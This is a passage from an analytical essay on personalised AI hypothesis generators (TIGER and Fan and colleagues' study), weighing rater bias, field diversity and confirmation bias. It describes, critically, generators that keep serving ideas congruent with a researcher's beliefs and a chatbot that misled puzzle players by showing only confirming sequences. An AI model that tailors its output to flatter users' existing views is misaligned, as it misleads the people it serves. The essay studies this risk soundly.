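Neither Gu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues asked their human raters how probable they thought each hypothesis was. The nearest equivalent is a plausibility score that the three language models gave in *TIGER* without reading the literature, but it is only one of seven scores in the total. The PhD researchers were also rating ideas for other people's requests in many fields, and may have had no firm beliefs about most of those ideas. Prior beliefs could therefore have influenced their ratings less than they would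 influence a specialist's ratings of ideas in their own field.

### Whether to personalise ideas

Gu and colleagues argue that ideas should suit the researcher who will assess and pursue them. A research project can take years, and people presumably work harder and better on questions that interest them. Researchers also have different skills and equipment, so the best idea for one laboratory may be useless to another. A small personal generator can also run on the researcher's own computer, so the researcher doesn't have to send unpublished ideas to a company.

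Personalisation could also keep a field from converging on the same ideas. The earlier model, in which a rating is an idea's quality plus its congruence with the rater's beliefs (β = 1), shows how. Suppose again that an idea's congruence for one rater correlates at 0.25 with its congruence for another. The table compares the best-rated of eight ideas when a large panel does the rating and when one researcher does:

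| Average for the winning idea | Rated by a panel | Rated by one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| Congruence with that researcher's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Congruence with the beliefs that all raters share | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The personal winner is about three times as congruent with the researcher's own beliefs and lower in quality, because no other raters cancel out the researcher's quirks. But it leans less towards the beliefs that everyone shares. A field of researchers with personal generators would therefore explore a wider range of ideas, though each researcher would see fewer that challenged them. The number of good ideas depends on whether the researchers' beliefs are sound, which the model leaves out here.

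A defender of personalisation can reply that a hypothesis that fits the researcher's beliefs still has to pass a test. The instructions in *TIGER* call for a comparison that could distinguish the proposed explanation from a plausible alternative, and the quality judge marks down ideas whose evidence could not refute the main claim. A researcher who runs such a test on a favourite hypothesis may find it is false.

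This reply is sound for each hypothesis taken separately, but it does not address the hypotheses that the generator never proposes. A generator that has learned which explanations a researcher favours could supply fair tests of those explanations for years without ever proposing the rival explanation that is true. The chatbot in the number puzzle misled players in a similar way, by showing them only sequences that fitted their guesses.

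The problem gets worse over time because the reward models in *TIGER* stay fixed once trained. A researcher who changed their mind after an experiment would keep receiving ideas that suited their old view until someone collected new ratings. Gu and colleagues list changing preferences as future work. A system that keeps learning has a different weakness, because its suggestions influence the choices it learns from next.

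Fan and colleagues tried a system of this second type with 20 researchers from quantum research, computer science, statistics and medicine. It mixed proposals from the personalised ranking with others from GPT-5.5, which had read the same record of the person's choices. When the two rankings differed and the researcher engaged more with one proposal than the other, by inspecting, editing or adopting it, that proposal came from the personalised ranking 68% of the time. Fan and colleagues point out that this measures immediate interest, not scientific results. Researchers may well be most interested in ideas they already agree with.

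Nobody in these studies carried out the proposed research, so it is unknown whether personal generators produce better or worse hypotheses. A researcher's preferences are a good reason to choose a different topic, method or scale of project from someone else's, so personalisation is easier to defend for those choices than for choosing which answer to expect. A developer could separate the two by asking raters how much they would like to investigate a question and, separately, how probable they think each answer is, and rewarding the generator only for the first rating.
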